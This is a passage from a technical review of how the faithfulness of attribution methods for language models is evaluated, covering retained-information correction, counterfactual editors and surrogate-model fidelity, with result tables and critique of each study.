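SmoothGrad did better on the transformer and integrated gradients on the other two networks, so the ranking of methods depends on the network. Pass rates can be compared across networks, and mask tokens can't distort them. But to rely on them, we have to assume that a network which gets the grammar right does so for grammatical reasons. In one sentence, a small transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, while all three attribution methods highlighted a singular noun that wasn't the subject. This may be because the methods were wrong or because the network was right by accident.

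The correlations are harder to compare across architectures because the transformer shrank from 16 layers to 4, while the LSTM and QRNN lost one layer each, and a smaller network can produce similar outputs to a larger one through different computations. Explanations sometimes improved in the smaller networks. On artificial sentences, for example, the QRNN's pass rate with integrated gradients rose from 0.797 to 0.981. Ding and Koehn therefore advise testing attribution methods on the exact configuration of interest.

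### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, return to removing words. They start from two scores by Zhao and Shan (2024) that treat each attribution sᵢ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping token i. A vector of zeros replaces every token that isn't kept. The scores use the Hellinger distance H between the next-token probabilities before and after, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

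$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\,H_0-H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{H_{\text{drop}}}{H_0}$$

H_keep is the distance when each token is kept with probability sᵢ, H_drop is the distance when each is kept with probability 1 − sᵢ, and H₀ is the distance when all tokens are set to zero. Soft-NS measures sufficiency, and Soft-NC measures comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both, unlike in ERASER.

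The problem is that a method with larger scores keeps more words. Huang and Chan found these values on IMDb reviews with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Expected words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores came second of the eight methods they tested, presumably because they kept the most text.

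Huang and Chan's remedy is to raise every score to a power α, chosen separately for each attribution so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a target π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Suppose one method gives four words the scores 0.81, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Both methods rank the words the same way, but the first keeps 1.37 words on average and the second keeps 2.1. With π = 0.525, α is 0.5 for the first method and 1 for the second, and their scores become identical. The correction can't raise a score of zero, so a method that gives zero to half the words can't reach a π above 0.5.

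They computed the corrected scores for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, averaging 15 random draws at each, and took the area under the curve. The tests covered IMDb, SST-2, BoolQ and two free-text tasks, answering "why" questions about stories and continuing biographies. For the free-text tasks, they scored every fifth generated token. Besides familiar methods, they tested DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a baseline; Value Zeroing, which zeroes one token's representation at a time; ReAGent, which replaces tokens with RoBERTa's suggestions; and their own Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. The table gives averages over the five datasets.

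| Method | Sufficiency, Llama 8B | Sufficiency, Mistral 7B | Comprehensiveness, Llama 8B | Comprehensiveness, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 0.919 | 0.520 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.887 | 0.517 |
| Input × gradient | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.493 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.878 | 0.490 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.458 | 0.864 | 0.499 |
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.365 | 0.779 | 0.499 |
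| Attention | 0.493 | 0.461 | 0.768 | 0.507 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.419 | 0.761 | 0.502 |

Random scores now come last on sufficiency, as they should, but on comprehensiveness they still beat three methods on Llama and two on Mistral. Huang and Chan note that the methods beat random scores mainly when π is above 0.5, but don't know whether this is because the task needs that much context or because the top-ranked words are in the wrong order.

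Huang and Chan conclude that Grad-ELLM is the strongest method on comprehensiveness. I find this less convincing than it looks in their table. Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama comes from BoolQ, where it scores 2.398. On the other four datasets, Value Zeroing and attention average 0.57, and Grad-ELLM averages 0.55. They also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses for each model and dataset using these same scores, but left most of the other methods at their default settings.

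The correction makes methods comparable only within a single model. On BoolQ, random scores have a comprehensiveness of 1.888 on Llama and 0.403 on Mistral, although they contain no information about either model. Part of this difference comes from dividing by H₀. H can't exceed 1, so a ratio near 2 requires an H₀ of about 0.5 or less, meaning that Llama's answer to a blank prompt was fairly close to its answer to the real one on at least some questions.

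In a variant of the test, Huang and Chan reused the attention weights from the intact prompt, so the model couldn't redirect its attention when words were removed. The random score on BoolQ fell to 0.691 on Llama, and Grad-ELLM dropped from first to seventh on average comprehensiveness. Much of the original score therefore reflected how Llama responds to missing words.

The ranking of methods carries over only partly from one model to the other. Grad-ELLM and DeepLIFT lead on comprehensiveness for both, but the rank correlation between the models is only about 0.24 across the eight methods other than random scores (calculated from the results for each dataset).

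### Replacing words with other words

Zeroed tokens still don't look like text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, let a second language model, the editor, write something plausible in the gaps:

1. Take the label the tested model predicts and the label it ranks second.
2. Compute an attribution for why the model preferred the first label to the second.
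3. Mask the top 10% of tokens and have the editor fill the gaps so that the text fits the second label.
4. If the prediction doesn't flip, mask another 10%, up to a limit of 50%.

The score is the average share of tokens masked, so lower is better. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained three models as editors by masking 5% to 50% of the tokens in labeled texts and teaching the models to restore them given the label. They tested two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned on each dataset and one trained to follow instructions in general.

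They also checked whether the altered texts were out-of-distribution for the tested model. They measured how probable 200 original texts were under the model, and called an altered text out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99% of these. The table shows the share of altered SST-2 reviews that were out-of-distribution, averaged over masking levels.

| Replacement | Fine-tuned model, words chosen by gradient size | Instruction model, words chosen by gradient size | Instruction model, words chosen by KernelSHAP |
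|---|---|---|---|
| Editor (Pythia-1.4B) | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Editor (GPT-J-6B) | 0.7% | 8.3% | 6.4% |
| Deletion | 0.3% | 19.9% | 81.4% |
| Attention masking | 0.1% | 80.9% | 74.1% |
| Mask token | 0.0% | 94.8% | 98.5% |

For the instruction model, the editors are clearly better than the alternatives. Deletion is a particularly unfair way to compare methods here, because removing the words KernelSHAP selects produces unfamiliar text four times as often as removing the words the gradient selects. Method rankings on this model also agreed well across the three editors, but not across the other operators.

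Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take the low numbers for the fine-tuned model to mean that it tolerates damaged text. But even the original texts should fail about 1% of the time, and texts full of mask tokens never failed. Fine-tuning may instead have made the model's probabilities useless for detecting odd text. The classifiers that Crothers and colleagues studied were also fine-tuned, and they still behaved erratically on masked inputs.

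An editor removes evidence but also adds evidence for the second label, so the test measures where such evidence would change the prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that the editor might exploit shortcuts in the tested model, and they tested only classification.

Their results come closer to a fair comparison of models than most. On SST-2 with the Pythia-1.4B editor, flipping a prediction with random rankings took 44.6% of tokens on the fine-tuned model and 44.8% on the instruction model, so the two were about equally easy to flip. Ranking by gradient size took 33.5% and 41.4% of tokens, and flipped 67.5% and 34.5% of predictions. Texts that never flip count as 50%, so those that did flip took about 25% of their tokens in both models. As with BERT and RoBERTa, the gap comes from how often predictions flip.

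Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that attribution methods are generally less effective on models without task-specific fine-tuning. That may be right, but the instruction model's predictions might also depend on more words, which would reduce even a perfect ranking's advantage over a random one.

### Comparing the attributions themselves

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested whether two models respond alike when the same text is missing, to learn when an open model can stand in for a closed one. They deleted one sentence at a time from BoolQ prompts and recorded the change in the log-odds of "true" against "false", summing the probabilities of nine spellings of each label to allow for different tokens. Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between the two models' changes.

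For eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, the median squared correlation between models was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. Deleting single words lowered the median for attributions to 0.168. Models that give the same answers can therefore depend on different parts of the prompt. But much of the agreement in predictions comes from models agreeing on which questions have the answer "true". Among questions whose correct answer is "false", the median was 0.407 for predictions and 0.429 for attributions.

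The two models' attributions agree partly because deleting the question moves both models away from their answers. When Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role, position and answers, a squared correlation of 0.175 remained. It fell to 0.017 when they left out the question and system prompt, while the squared correlation on passage sentences without shuffling was still 0.404. Random variation between runs explains little of the disagreement, but hosted models can change over time. Gemini gave identical results in five repeats, but these correlated at only 0.925 with a run from about two months earlier.

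This method directly compares how models respond to deletion, but not how faithful their explanations are. It uses those responses as the attributions, so it can't show whether deleting a sentence had an effect because its content was missing or because the remaining prompt was strange. Chlenski and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar prompts may have side effects.

It also needs probabilities that companies may not provide. The hosted models returned only the 19 most likely tokens, so a label could be missing when a model gave the other label a very high probability. Chlenski and colleagues left these cases out of the BoolQ results. Replacing the missing probabilities with an extreme value would have lowered the median agreement between hosted models from 0.521 to 0.133. They couldn't include the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't give users token probabilities.
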